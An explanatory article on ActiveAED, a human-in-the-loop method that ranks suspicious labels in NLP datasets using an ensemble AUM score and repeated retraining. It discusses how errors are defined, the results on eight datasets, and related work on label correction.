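# ActiveAED: Finding Annotation Errors with a Human in the Loop

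## What counts as an annotation error

Leon Weber (who now publishes as Leon Weber-Genzel) and Barbara Plank introduced ActiveAED, a method for finding wrong labels in language datasets, in a May 2023 paper. It ranks a dataset's labels by how suspicious they look, has a person correct the top of the list, and then ranks the rest again with the corrections in place.

The datasets come from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. An annotator reads a film review and marks it positive or negative, or goes through a news report and marks each name as a person, a location or an organisation. Models learn from labels like these, and researchers test the models against more labels of the same kind. A model therefore learns something false from a wrong label in the training data, and is marked down for a right answer when a label in the test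 data is wrong. Annotators often disagree without any of them having made a mistake, so a method for finding errors needs some way to decide which disagreements involve errors.

### Incorrect, inconsistent and ambiguous labels

ActiveAED takes its evaluation set-up from *Annotation Error Detection*, a survey by Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022) that also provides a set of definitions. They call a label *incorrect* if the item has one true label and the dataset gives it another. Their example comes from CoNLL-2003, a widely used collection of newswire with the names marked up, where "Durban" is tagged in one place as a person. In context it is clearly the South African city, so the tag should be location.

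An item is *ambiguous* if at least two labels are valid in context. In "They were visiting relatives", the word "visiting" is a verb if they had gone to see relatives, and an adjective if they were relatives who had come to visit. Choosing one label over the other is neither correct nor incorrect in itself.

Ambiguity can still lead to a fault in the dataset. When an item allows more than one label and annotators choose differently in similar places, Klie and colleagues call the label *inconsistent*. In a CoNLL-2003 report of Stefan Edberg beating the Wimbledon champion Richard Krajicek, "Wimbledon" is tagged as a location in the body but as a miscellaneous name in the headline, where it has the same role. Sports teams are also tagged inconsistently, with the football club Fiorentina labelled as an organisation and the Japanese national team as a location.

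Klie and colleagues call both incorrect and inconsistent labels erroneous, but the two are not equally easy to detect automatically. They sorted 293 known errors in CoNLL-2003 by how many of 16 detection methods caught each one. Inconsistencies made up half of the 50 easiest errors and around three quarters of the 165 hardest. Their explanation is that inconsistencies are common in this dataset, so a model trained on the existing labels has little basis for flagging either choice, whereas a city tagged as a person is rare and stands out.

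### Plank's "human label variation"

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) defines human label variation as plausible variation in annotation. It can arise because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, people see the matter differently, or several answers are right. In one of Plank's examples, somebody asks whether everything is OK and gets the answer "I'm just mad at my agent", which could be read as a yes or a no. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold, when often they can. She counts differences as errors when they come from causes such as a slip of attention.

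That definition depends heavily on plausibility, which nobody can judge from the label alone. Later papers by Plank and her co-authors focus on the annotator's reasons instead. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, count a label as an error when the annotator assigned it for an invalid reason, for instance after misunderstanding the instructions or selecting the wrong option by accident. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, use nearly the same definition and apply it to preference data, the human judgements of which model answer is better, which developers use to train chatbots.

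The survey's terms do not quite match Plank's. Klie and colleagues start from a finished dataset with one label per item, whereas Plank starts from several annotators' labels before anyone has merged them. *EVADE* (2025), a later paper on error detection, also notes that the survey concentrates on single-label tasks, while errors also occur on items where several labels are valid. The two schemes treat inconsistent labels differently. If both tags for "Wimbledon" are defensible, Plank's definition would seem to make the difference between them variation, while the survey's definition makes it a fault to be found and fixed.

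### How many conflicts are real errors

Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), in *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?*, tried to measure how much disagreement between annotators is error. They studied part-of-speech tagging, the task of marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They gave annotators with linguistics degrees twelve coarse tags and deliberately provided no guidelines for the hard cases. The annotators disagreed on, for example, whether "social" in "social media" is an adjective or part of a noun, and whether "his" in "his car" is a determiner or a pronoun. Their disagreements were similar across newswire, tweets and transcribed speech, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.87. Lay people on a crowdsourcing platform disagreed on much the same cases, a consistency that random mistakes would not produce.

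They then ran an algorithm over a section of *Wall Street Journal* text to find words that carried different tags in identical surroundings, which produced 440 pairs of confused tags. Three linguists with doctorates judged whether each tag in each pair was plausible in its context, and their raw agreement was 86%. Only about 20% of the conflicting annotations were actual errors. The rest were hard cases for which each tag had some linguistic motivation. The errors made up less than 2% of all annotations. The team also asked nine members of linguistics faculties to pick their favourite analysis for ten of the hard examples, and the nine disagreed on eight of them.

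An algorithm that looks for conflicting tags cannot find a mistake that the annotators made every time, or one on a word whose surroundings never recur. The 20% therefore applies only to visible conflicts, and the text may contain more errors. Xu and colleagues cite a more recent analysis of two preference datasets that found a similar proportion. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were due purely to annotation error.

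Plank, Hovy and Søgaard also tested whether a classifier could separate the errors from the hard cases. They trained it on the 440 pairs, using only surface features of the words. On balanced data, with as many errors as hard cases, it reached an F1 of about 70% on errors. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are errors, with recall, the share of errors that the method flags. In real data, hard cases outnumber errors by about four to one, so precision would be lower. They concluded that learning to detect errors is often not worthwhile.

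Nine years later Plank co-wrote an error detector. In between, in her 2022 paper, she called the need to "tease apart errors from signal" an important challenge, described existing work on error detection as "largely overlooked", and asked for theory on what separates an error from a hard case.

The two projects are more compatible than they look, because they use the machine for different tasks. The 2014 classifier received a conflict and had to decide whether it was a mistake or a hard case. ActiveAED searches a whole dataset for labels that look wrong, and a person decides whether they are. The case for searching had also grown stronger. Klie and colleagues put the share of incorrect annotations at around 2% in several standard datasets, and above 5% in some. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an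 algorithm to pick out suspicious test labels in ten benchmarks, had people check them, and estimated that at least 3.3% were wrong on average. Plank and her colleagues had treated a 2% error rate as negligible in 2014, but a similar rate was a reason to build detectors in 2022. How much such a rate matters depends largely on what the labels are for. When the best models are within a point or two of a perfect score, a 2% error rate is as large as the gap that researchers want to measure. Even so, Northcutt and his co-authors found that correcting or removing the errors did not change the relative ranking of models on these benchmarks.

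The treatment of one small dataset shows how much the definition matters. Plank, Hovy and Søgaard had two annotators tag 500 tweets. When Klie and colleagues tested detection methods on these tweets, they counted every word on which the annotators differed as an error, which made 931 of the 7,876 labels (nearly 12%) erroneous. Weber and Plank otherwise followed Klie and colleagues' choice of datasets but left this one out, saying it contains only ambiguities and no corrected errors. The question is also unsettled in the wider field. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes most current work as assuming either that all label variation is noise or that all of it is genuine.

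### Flaggers and scorers

Annotation error detection (AED) methods automatically find labels that are likely to be wrong, so that people can check only those. Klie and colleagues reimplemented 18 such methods and divided them into two kinds. A *flagger* classifies each label as an error or not. The simplest flagger trains a model on the dataset and flags every label that differs from the model's prediction. A *scorer* gives each label a number, which is used to rank the dataset. One common scorer uses the probability that a trained model gives to the assigned label, with a lower probability making the label more suspicious.

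Suppose a model gives the person tag on "Durban" a probability of 1% and the location tag on "Wimbledon" a probability of 40%, and in both cases gives another tag a higher probability. A flagger marks both labels as errors without ranking them, while a scorer ranks "Durban" far above "Wimbledon". Someone with time to check only 200 of 20,000 labels needs that ranking, though it doesn't show where to stop. ActiveAED is a scorer because it has to choose which labels to send to the annotator first.

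Ambiguous items will turn up near the top of such lists too. Klie and colleagues accept this because in their view AED uncovers problems whatever the cause, and an ambiguous item deserves a second look. The dataset's makers can correct it, drop it, rewrite their guidelines, or change the task to accept more than one label. But in their evaluation, Klie and colleagues measured only how well the methods detect errors and inconsistencies, and left the detection of ambiguity for later.

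The easiest way to handle a suspicious label is to delete the item, which Weber and Plank consider reasonable for training data. This does not work for test data, because detection methods also flag hard items with correct labels. Removing those items makes the test easier, so every model appears better than it is.

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) used a noise detector that flagged about 15,000 of some 500,000 items in SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 of the flagged items without seeing the original labels and judged 76% to be mislabelled or ambiguous. If this small sample is representative, deleting every flagged item would discard about 3,600 sound ones. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a third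 of the flagged items they checked were sound. Both results count ambiguous items together with mislabelled ones, so the share of plain errors can only be lower. This is why people usually review the flagged labels in test sets and correct them by hand.

### Average precision

To compare scorers, researchers take a dataset whose errors they already know and see how near the top of the ranking those errors land. The usual measure is average precision (AP). Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, sets out the calculation. Go down the list, stop at each error, and note what share of the items so far are errors. AP is the mean of those shares. With R errors in all, and the i-th of them at rank nᵢ,

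AP = (1/R) × Σ (i / nᵢ).

If a scorer ranks six items and the two errors among them are at ranks 1 and 3, the share of errors among the items up to each of those ranks is 1/1 and 2/3. Average precision (AP) is the mean of these shares, (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 83%. Errors at ranks 1 and 2 would give 100%, and errors at ranks 5 and 6 would give 27%. AP is therefore higher when a scorer puts errors early, where a person with limited time will see them, and it needs no cut-off.

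A random ranking scores roughly the share of errors in the data. Bestgen shows that this approximation is poor for very short lists. In the six-item case, a random ranking scores 53% on average, although only a third of the items are errors. From about 600 items upwards, the gap is less than one percentage point.

This baseline matters when interpreting ActiveAED's results because it differs so much between datasets. In IMDb, a set of film reviews, 725 of 25,000 items have a wrong label, or 2.9%. In SI-Companies, a set of 500 texts with several labels each, Weber and Plank count a whole text as an error if at least one of its labels is wrong, which is true of 454 texts, or 90.8%. An AP of 90% would therefore be far above chance on IMDb but no better than chance on SI-Companies.

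AP also depends on which items are listed as true errors, and so on how an error is defined. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ranked the items of seven benchmarks for large language models by how strongly the answers of 114 models suggested that the answer key was wrong. According to reference judgements compiled by a language model, 95% of the top 200 items were mislabelled. They distinguished mislabelled items from subjective ones, which have no single defensible answer. The ranking's AP was 84% when only mislabelled items counted as errors and 76% when subjective items counted too, even though a longer list of errors raises the expected AP of a random ranking.

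## How ActiveAED scores labels and uses corrections

When a person has time to check n labels, the usual method is to run a scorer once and correct any errors among the n top-ranked items. Weber and Plank found it striking that the scorer doesn't use these corrections to update the ranking, even though the person is making them anyway. In ActiveAED, the person corrects errors in only the top k items, where k is much smaller than n. The model then trains again on the partly corrected dataset and produces a new ranking, from which the person checks the next k items. This repeats until the person has checked n labels.

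The paper's hypothesis is that re-ranking makes error detection more accurate without extra human work. With or without re-ranking, a person checks n items ranked by suspicion, so the results are directly comparable. The first k checks are the same either way, so any benefit must come later. Re-ranking does require much more computation.

### The error score

A model trains by going through the dataset several times, and each pass is an epoch. After every epoch the model gives each possible label of an item a probability. ActiveAED takes the probability of the strongest rival label, subtracts that of the assigned label, and averages the difference over all E epochs:

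s = (1/E) × Σ [highest p(other label) − p(assigned label)].

The score lies between −1 and +1, and a higher score makes the label more suspicious.

For a film review that can only be positive or negative, the model might give the assigned label probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 over three epochs, and the other label 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The differences are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, which average to a score of +0.53. If a correctly labelled review has these probabilities the other way round, the differences are negative, so it scores −0.53 and ranks far down the list.

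This is a version of the area under the margin (AUM), which Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) devised for image datasets in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*. They give the example of a photograph of a bird labelled as a dog. Training on that photograph moves the model towards predicting "dog" for it, but training on the correctly labelled birds moves the prediction towards "bird", because the photograph resembles them. The second effect is stronger for most of training. The model can fit the wrong label only by memorising something peculiar to that photograph, which tends to happen late. When a label is correct, similar items support it from the start.

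Large networks can eventually memorise even randomly assigned labels, so a fully trained model's predictions on its own training data are poor evidence of whether the labels are correct. Averaging over epochs helps because it includes predictions made before the network fit the wrong labels. Pleiss and colleagues also stop training about halfway, before the network can memorise the difficult items. Weber and Plank instead set the number of epochs by dataset size, from 5 for IMDb to 40 for the much smaller SI-Companies and its two sister datasets.

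Correct labels on unusual items can also get suspicious scores. In one test, Pleiss and colleagues corrupted 40% of the labels in CIFAR100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Up to 40% of the correctly labelled pictures ended up on the wrong side of zero, meaning that on average the model rated some other class higher. Zero therefore doesn't work as a general cut-off. To find one, they move some of the training items into an invented extra class, where every label is wrong by construction, and check what scores those items get. They then delete everything that scores as badly. ActiveAED is a scorer, so it doesn't need this step.

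Weber and Plank made two changes to the original AUM formula. They reversed the subtraction, so that a high score suggests an error instead of a low one, which doesn't affect the ranking. They also replaced logits with probabilities, which does. Logits are the raw numbers that a network computes for each label before a final step turns them into probabilities. They have no upper limit, whereas the difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. With two labels, a logit gap of 2 corresponds to a probability gap of 0.76, and a logit gap of 6 to a probability gap of 0.995. The larger gap therefore counts three times as much as the smaller one in the original formula, but only about 1.3 times as much in ActiveAED's. This reduces the influence that a single epoch with extremely confident predictions has on the average. Weber and Plank say they chose probabilities because they worked better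 in their experiments.

With only two labels, the formula turns out to be a familiar score in disguise. The rival's probability is then 1 minus that of the assigned label, which makes each epoch's difference 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of the assigned label. Averaged over the epochs,

s = 1 − 2 × (average p).

With two labels, ranking items from highest to lowest s gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest average p. Average p is the "confidence" score from *Dataset Cartography*, which Weber and Plank use as a separate baseline, and the two baselines get identical results on IMDb. They can differ when there are three or more labels. If the assigned label has a probability of 0.3, average confidence is the same whether one other label has 0.7 or two others have 0.35 each. AUM gives the item 0.4 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so a clear preference for another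 label raises the error score much more than general uncertainty does.

### Ten models instead of one

ActiveAED computes this score many times for each item and combines the results. It uses ordinary cross-validation, splitting the dataset into ten parts, or folds, and training ten models, each with a different fold left out. Every item is therefore in the training data of nine models and new to the tenth. Each model gives every item an AUM score based on all of that model's training epochs.

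ActiveAED averages the nine scores from models that trained on the item, and then averages the result with the single score from the model that did not:

s = ½ × (mean of the nine training scores + held-out score).

The held-out score has as much weight as the nine training scores combined. If the training scores average 0.10 and the held-out score is 0.60, the final score is 0.35, whereas a plain average of all ten would be 0.15.

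That weight is justified because the held-out model was not trained on the item's label and so cannot have memorised it. In the example, the other nine models may have partly learned the wrong label, which would pull their scores down to 0.10, while the tenth still gives the alternative label a clearly higher probability. But a held-out model will still miss a mistake that annotators made throughout the dataset, because it has learned that mistake from the other folds.

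Weber and Plank justify both halves of the score with earlier findings. Averaging several models should improve calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right, and Klie and colleagues had shown that better calibration helps error detection. They had also found that detection methods benefit from predictions on unseen data. Many existing methods already use cross-validation for that reason, but they keep only the finished models' predictions on held-out data. ActiveAED also uses information computed during training, which those methods discard.

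The formula printed in the preprint most likely contains a misprint. It divides the sum of the training scores by E − 1, the number of epochs minus one. Weber and Plank's text explicitly describes an average of C − 1 scores, where C is the number of folds, so with ten folds the divisor should be nine. The two divisors are equal for the datasets with ten epochs, including CoNLL-2003. With 40 epochs, the printed formula would shrink the training half of the score to less than a quarter of its proper size, and with five epochs it would more than double it.

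### One round of correction

ActiveAED starts each round by training the ten models, all copies of DistilRoBERTa, a small language model with 82 million parameters. It then scores every item that nobody has checked yet and passes the 50 with the highest scores to the annotator, who replaces any wrong labels with the true ones. The method assumes that each item has a true label. The 50 checked items then drop out of the ranking but stay in the training data for later rounds.

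Weber and Plank chose 50 texts per round because an annotator can get through that many in one session and because it produced a visible gain after a single round on SI-Flights, one of the two datasets they used for development. A round covers a tenth of SI-Flights, which has 500 texts, but only a five-hundredth of IMDb.

A user can stop when the budget runs out or when the share of errors in the latest batch falls below a chosen level. In the experiments, the loop ran for 40 rounds or until it had covered the whole dataset. Forty rounds require 2,000 checks and 400 trained models, whereas plain AUM needs a single training run. Weber and Plank call this extra computation a major limitation. They estimate that the whole project, including development, took around 1,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

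In datasets with a label on every word, ActiveAED scores each word separately and gives the sentence the highest of those scores. A ten-word sentence with one label at +0.7 and nine at −0.9 therefore scores +0.7, whereas the average, −0.74, would make the probable error easy to miss. The annotator then corrects the whole sentence, which Weber and Plank consider more realistic than correcting isolated words. Using the highest score also gives long sentences more chances of scoring high.

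Weber and Plank leave to future work the question of why corrections improve the ranking of labels that nobody has touched. One possible reason is that the retrained model learns from fewer errors. Suppose a dataset of flight queries contains 30 nearly identical requests, 12 of them with the same wrong label, and a model learns only the proportions. It gives the wrong label a probability of 0.4 and the right one 0.6, so each of the 12 errors scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. After the annotator corrects six of them, the retrained model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.2 and the right one 0.8, so each of the six remaining errors scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

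By the same arithmetic, the loop would fail if 18 of the 30 labels were wrong. The model would give the wrong label a higher probability, and the 12 correct labels would look like errors. The annotator would check those 12 and confirm them all. Confirming a label doesn't change the training data, so the next set of models would have nothing new to learn from.

### Earlier methods with a person in the loop

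Weber and Plank write that, to their knowledge, only one of the existing detection methods they list, from 2006, had been developed or evaluated with a human in the loop. They set it apart because that work used error detection as one component of a larger system, tested it on a single dataset and did not compare it with competing detectors.

The exception is Vlachos's *Active Annotation* (2006), which aimed to create training data for biomedical text, a field that had hardly any. An automatic tagger labels the text badly, and a second model trains on the result. The program ranks the labels, starting with those where the second model disagrees with the tagger and is also uncertain. A person corrects a batch, the model trains again on the partly corrected data, and the loop repeats until the person stops or nothing is left to check. ActiveAED's procedure is the same except for the source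 of the initial labels and the choice of score.

Vlachos simulated both the errors and their correction by corrupting the labels in text where gene names were already marked, then letting the program look up the original labels in batches of 2,000 words. The loop beat checking words at random in every test, though with the noisiest labels only after a slow start. Early on, each error the loop corrected improved the model less than an error found at random. The loop finds wrong labels that differ from the model's predictions, and such labels have done the model little harm. The harmful errors are the ones the model has learned to reproduce with confidence, and these look just like correct labels, as with the 18 wrong flight queries.

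Weber and Plank do not mention two later papers that also put a person in the loop. In *Detecting annotation noise in automatically labelled data*, Rehbein and Ruppenhofer (2017) based their method on active learning, in which a model chooses the items a person should label next. They believed they were the first to use active learning to find errors in automatically labelled text, but Vlachos had done something very similar eleven years earlier.

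They had seven taggers label the same text with parts of speech. A statistical model, originally designed to estimate the reliability of crowdworkers, estimated how reliable each tagger was and picked the word whose true tag was most uncertain. A person supplied the tag, which replaced one randomly chosen tagger's prediction and guided the model's next estimate. The program then picked another word. They retrained the reliability model after each answer but never retrained the taggers, because some took hours to train and the annotator would have had to wait.

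In a simulation on 5,000 words of *Wall Street Journal* text, 41 of the first 100 words the method picked had wrong tags. Picking the words the taggers disagreed on most found 13 errors. After 500 checks, the share of correct tags had risen from 97.6% to 99.3%. Most of the 33 remaining errors confused adjectives with participles, which people also find hard to tell apart. An example is "closed" in "Companies were closed yesterday".

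Rehbein and Ruppenhofer then tried the method with real people, which neither Vlachos nor Weber and Plank did. One trained annotator checked 500 words of online questions and answers in 135 minutes and found 41% of the errors. Another checked 500 words of weblogs in 157 minutes and found 59%. A simulated annotator who is never wrong had found 51% and 65%, respectively.

A year later, Rehbein and Ruppenhofer (2018), in *Sprucing up the trees*, extended the method to parse trees, which record how the words of a sentence depend on one another. They included trees annotated by people, whereas the earlier work had covered only machine output. A linguist checked 200 selected words in a German collection and disagreed with the existing annotation on 96. A second linguist agreed with the first on 71 of those, so at least 35.5% of the selected words were errors. As before, the parsers that analysed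 the text were trained only once.

The ActiveAED paper's novelty claim is too strong as a description of the field. A loop of ranking, correcting and retraining had existed since 2006, and by 2018 linguists had used a related method to find errors in human annotation. In that method, by Rehbein and Ruppenhofer, corrections change how far the program trusts each tagger or parser, while in ActiveAED the models that read the text learn from the corrected labels. Vlachos's model also learned from corrected labels, but he compared his loop only with other ways of choosing words to check, chiefly random selection, and never with ranking the words once by the same score. Rehbein and Ruppenhofer came closer to that comparison. They tested their method against one that ranked words by a disagreement that corrections did not alter, but it also used a different score. For ActiveAED, Weber and Plank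 ran the same ensemble with and without corrections on eight datasets, so the effect of the corrections can be measured. They also devised the ensembling scheme.

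## How much the human in the loop improved detection

Weber and Plank tested ActiveAED on eight datasets covering five tasks. IMDb and SST contain film reviews labelled by sentiment. GUM has part-of-speech labels for every word, and CoNLL-2003 has labels for names. ATIS contains questions to an airline information service, labelled by what the person wants, such as a fare or a flight time. SI-Flights, SI-Forex and SI-Companies are for slot filling, which means marking the pieces of a request that a program needs to act on it.

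Five of these datasets contain real mistakes that people had already found and corrected. For ATIS, SST and GUM, Weber and Plank created the errors by replacing 5% of the labels at random.

In the experiment, a program took the place of the human annotator. Whenever ActiveAED required a check, the program looked up the label in the corrected dataset, so it never made a mistake. Simulating annotators this way is standard practice in active learning research, and Weber and Plank acknowledge that it leaves out variation between annotators and within one annotator's work.

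Three baselines ranked the items in each dataset once: the average confidence score from *Dataset Cartography*, AUM, and classification uncertainty. Classification uncertainty uses only the probability that a fully trained model gives to the assigned label of an item it did not train on. AUM was tested with logits, as in the original method, and with probabilities. Every method used DistilRoBERTa.

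The table gives average precision in percent, as the mean of three runs with different random seeds. A random ranking would score roughly the percentage of items that contain errors.

| Dataset | Errors | Items with errors | Best baseline | ActiveAED without the loop | Full ActiveAED | Gain from the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | random | 4.8% | 98.0 | 98.7 | 98.6 | −0.1 |
| SST | random | 5.0% | 47.1 | 52.9 | 53.0 | +0.1 |
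| GUM | random | 49.4% | 99.5 | 98.4 | 98.5 | +0.1 |
| IMDb | real | 2.9% | 31.6 | 36.0 | 36.6 | +0.6 |
| SI-Companies | real | 90.8% | 97.5 | 97.9 | 99.3 | +1.4 |
| CoNLL-2003 | real | 4.1% | 30.2 | 31.7 | 33.3 | +1.6 |
| SI-Forex | real | 27.5% | 84.2 | 85.5 | 89.7 | +4.2 |
| SI-Flights | real | 44.8% | 80.9 | 80.3 | 86.6 | +6.3 |

### Separating the loop from the ensemble

The full ActiveAED method beat the best baseline on seven datasets, by 0.6 points on ATIS up to 5.9 on SST. This is a demanding comparison because the best baseline differs between datasets, and someone with a new dataset would not know which to pick. On GUM, ActiveAED scored one point below the original AUM, but every method scored above 98% there.

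Most of these wins do not depend on the corrections. Without the loop, ActiveAED is an ensemble of ten models that ranks the dataset once, and it already beats the best baseline on six datasets. The ensemble alone accounts for 5.8 of the 5.9 points gained on SST and 4.4 of the 5.0 on IMDb. SI-Flights is the only dataset where ActiveAED needs the loop to beat the best baseline.

The loop improved results on seven of the eight datasets, as Weber and Plank report, but two of those gains were only 0.1 points. On SST, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.2 points with the loop and 0.4 without it, so a gain of 0.1 is indistinguishable from zero. The 0.6-point gain on IMDb is not much larger than the standard deviation of 0.4 points without the loop. The four larger gains are well above this noise. On SI-Flights, for instance, the gain is about ten times the standard deviation. However, there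 were only three runs, all trained on the same errors, so they cannot show how much the results would change with different errors.

The loop's largest gain was on SI-Flights, one of the two development datasets, along with ATIS. Weber and Plank used both to devise the method and choose its settings, so this gain is on data that influenced the design. They kept SI-Forex and SI-Companies for the final test, but these are sister datasets of SI-Flights. Outside the SI datasets, the largest gain was 1.6 points, on CoNLL-2003.

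Weber and Plank call the loop the main driver of the improvement on all three SI datasets. For SI-Forex, this is true relative to the best baseline, classification uncertainty, which the ensemble alone beats by only 1.3 points before the loop adds another 4.2. But ActiveAED builds on AUM with probabilities, which scored 81.1% in a single training run. Relative to that score, the ensemble adds 4.4 points, slightly more than the loop.

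Switching from logits to probabilities takes no extra work and mattered as much as either. It raised plain AUM by 14.5 points on SI-Forex, 7.5 on SST and 6.3 on SI-Flights. GUM was the only dataset where logits did better.

### Random errors and real errors

The human in the loop improved detection more on each of the five datasets with real errors than on any of the three with randomly placed errors. Weber and Plank do not discuss this pattern, but it fits the flight-query example, where correcting some copies of a repeated mistake made the others easier to detect. Correcting a randomly placed error does not help the retrained model find others.

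Eight datasets are too few to show when the human in the loop helps. The rankings for ATIS and GUM were nearly perfect without the loop, so it could add little. SST is more informative because it had plenty of room for improvement and still gained only 0.1 points. Dataset size may also matter, since each round covers a much larger share of a small dataset. But size alone does not explain the differences, because CoNLL-2003 is more than twice as large as SST and gained more.

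Taneja and Goel (2024) found in *Can Active Label Correction Improve LLM-based Modular AI Systems?* that random label errors on ATIS hurt a classifier much less than errors made by a large language model (LLM). They had GPT-3.5 label the training questions, and it got 29.8% of them wrong. A classifier trained on these labels reached 84.0% accuracy. When they instead replaced the same share of the correct labels at random, the classifier reached 97.2%, close to the 98.2% it reached with no errors. The LLM's mistakes were plausible, mostly on questions that lie between two categories. ActiveAED's near-perfect score on ATIS's random errors is therefore weak evidence that it could find plausible mistakes like these.

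Weber and Plank suspect that the low scores on IMDb and CoNLL-2003 come partly from incomplete error annotations. People had looked for errors only among labels that an algorithm had already flagged, so any mistake the algorithm missed still counts as a correct label. If ActiveAED ranks such a mistake near the top, its average precision falls, and the simulated annotator confirms the wrong label. Still, the five highest-scoring items in each dataset were all real errors. One was an IMDb review labeled "negative" that calls a film "pure genius" and gives it 9.5 out of 10.

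### What the gain saves

Based on the dataset sizes, the experiment's limit of 2,000 checks is enough to cover all 500 to 520 texts in each SI dataset and all 1,117 sentences in GUM. It covers 40% of ATIS, 23% of SST, 11% of CoNLL-2003 and 8% of IMDb.

On the small datasets, the simulated annotator ends up checking everything and finds every error with or without the loop. Average precision measures only how early the errors turn up. A better order could let a person stop early, but Weber and Plank do not report how many checks this would save. On SI-Companies, the rise in average precision from 97.9% to 99.3% could save almost none, because only 46 of the 500 texts are free of errors and anyone cleaning the dataset has to read nearly all of it.

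For SI-Flights and CoNLL-2003, Weber and Plank plot precision against recall, with and without the loop. Retraining brings little or no gain until the annotator has found more than about 40% of the errors, which is around 90 texts in SI-Flights and 300 sentences in CoNLL-2003. They suggest starting with a scorer that needs less compute and switching to the full ensemble later, but they did not test this.

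The loop helps most on the SI datasets, where a person could check everything in ten or eleven sessions of 50. It helps much less on IMDb, where a full check would take 500 sessions and a good ranking is most needed. CoNLL-2003 provides the strongest evidence for the loop because it is a large dataset with real errors and was not used in development. Whether the 1.6-point gain on CoNLL-2003 justifies training ten models per round depends on the relative cost of computing and annotation. On SI-Flights, ten rounds require 100 training runs to improve the order of 500 texts. Weber and Plank estimate that the whole project's computing emitted about 121 kg of carbon dioxide.

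### Batch size and a cheaper version

Weber and Plank varied the batch size on the two development datasets. On SI-Flights, doubling the batch from 50 to 100 texts made almost no difference, but a batch of 200 lowered average precision from 86.6% to 82.7%. With batches that large, the method can re-rank the 500 texts only twice, though it still keeps 2.4 of the 6.3 percentage points gained from the loop. On ATIS, where the loop does not help, the batch size had no real effect.

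Half of the ensemble score comes from the held-out score and half from the nine training scores. Removing the held-out score lowered the result by 2.3 points on SI-Flights and 0.3 on ATIS. Removing the training scores lowered the ATIS result by 1.2 points but raised SI-Flights to 89.2%, 2.6 points above the published method. The equal weighting is therefore a compromise between the two datasets, which suggests that Weber and Plank did not simply choose whatever worked best on SI-Flights.

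Weber and Plank also added the loop to single-run scorers, without an ensemble. On SI-Flights, AUM improved by 7.4 points and average confidence by 6.9. On ATIS, confidence improved by 0.8 points and AUM got 0.2 worse. Confidence had scored 79.2% on SI-Flights without corrections, so the loop brings it to about 86.1%. That is nearly as good as full ActiveAED, which reaches 86.6% on this dataset with ten times as many training runs. Weber and Plank did not test the single-run version on the other six datasets.

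### Annotators who make mistakes

Rehbein and Ruppenhofer's tests showed that real annotators are less reliable than the simulated one. In ActiveAED, a mistaken correction would also stay in the data, because nobody checks the same item twice. No published study appears to have run ActiveAED with real annotators, so the evidence on how much their mistakes matter comes from related problems.

Active learning is one such problem. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, paid nine or ten crowd workers per dataset to label 3,000 texts each. Average accuracy was 74% on news topics, 79% on consumer complaints and 56.5% on film genres. The researchers then used these labels to compare eight ways of choosing what to label. No method was best on every dataset, but methods that used several workers per text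 tended to do better than those that tried to pick the single best worker. Every worker disagreed with the official label on 89 of the news articles, so some official labels may be wrong.

Active selection can make an annotator's mistakes more damaging. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Forhad and Shi, 2026) simulated annotators who sometimes give a wrong label. At a moderate error rate, a model trained on actively selected items did worse than one trained on randomly selected items, because the actively selected items have more influence on what the model learns. Spending 20% of the same budget on relabelling old items helped, even when those items were picked at random and relabelled by the same unreliable annotator. The analysis assumes that mistakes are independent, so a second look will usually correct them. That is reasonable for lapses of attention, but an annotator who has misunderstood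 the guidelines will probably repeat the mistake.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) also supports having annotators check labels a second time. It describes a case study with real annotators on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with them. When shown the model's answer, the annotators adopted it or combined it with their own in about half of the cases. The project has since added a phase in which annotators recheck finished images, partly because the guidelines changed during the work. ActiveAED has no such step, though a user could add one by returning checked items to the ranking.

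### Larger models and generated text

Taneja and Goel also applied repeated correction to GPT-3.5's labels for ATIS, using a simulated annotator who checked 2.5% of the data per round. After 13 rounds, a classifier trained on the partly corrected data came within 1% of one trained on correct labels. Their own variant, which temporarily accepts the classifier's most confident corrections and leaves out items that still look wrong, needed nine rounds. They compared these loops with one another and with random checking, but not with ranking the data once, so their results do not show how much retraining contributes.

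*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs without retraining them. The two datasets pair English sentences with translations into formal logic, and a manual review found about 42% of the translations wrong in both. The language model Gemma 4 judged each translation and rewrote those it rejected, and a simulated annotator then checked the most doubtful items first. To get 90% of the translations correct, the annotator had to check 20% of the items in FOLIO and 5% in MALLS. Checking the original data in random order would have required 76% for either dataset. Some of the reduction in checking comes from the model's rewriting rather than the ranking. When the model translated every sentence afresh and the annotator checked the results in random order, reaching 90% required checking 61% of FOLIO and 29% of MALLS.

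*EVADE*, which Plank co-wrote, also relies on LLMs' judgements and has no correction loop. ActiveAED needs a loop more because its models train on the dataset's own labels, including the wrong ones, and correcting those labels undoes some of the harm. An LLM that judges labels without training on them avoids this problem, although it makes other mistakes.

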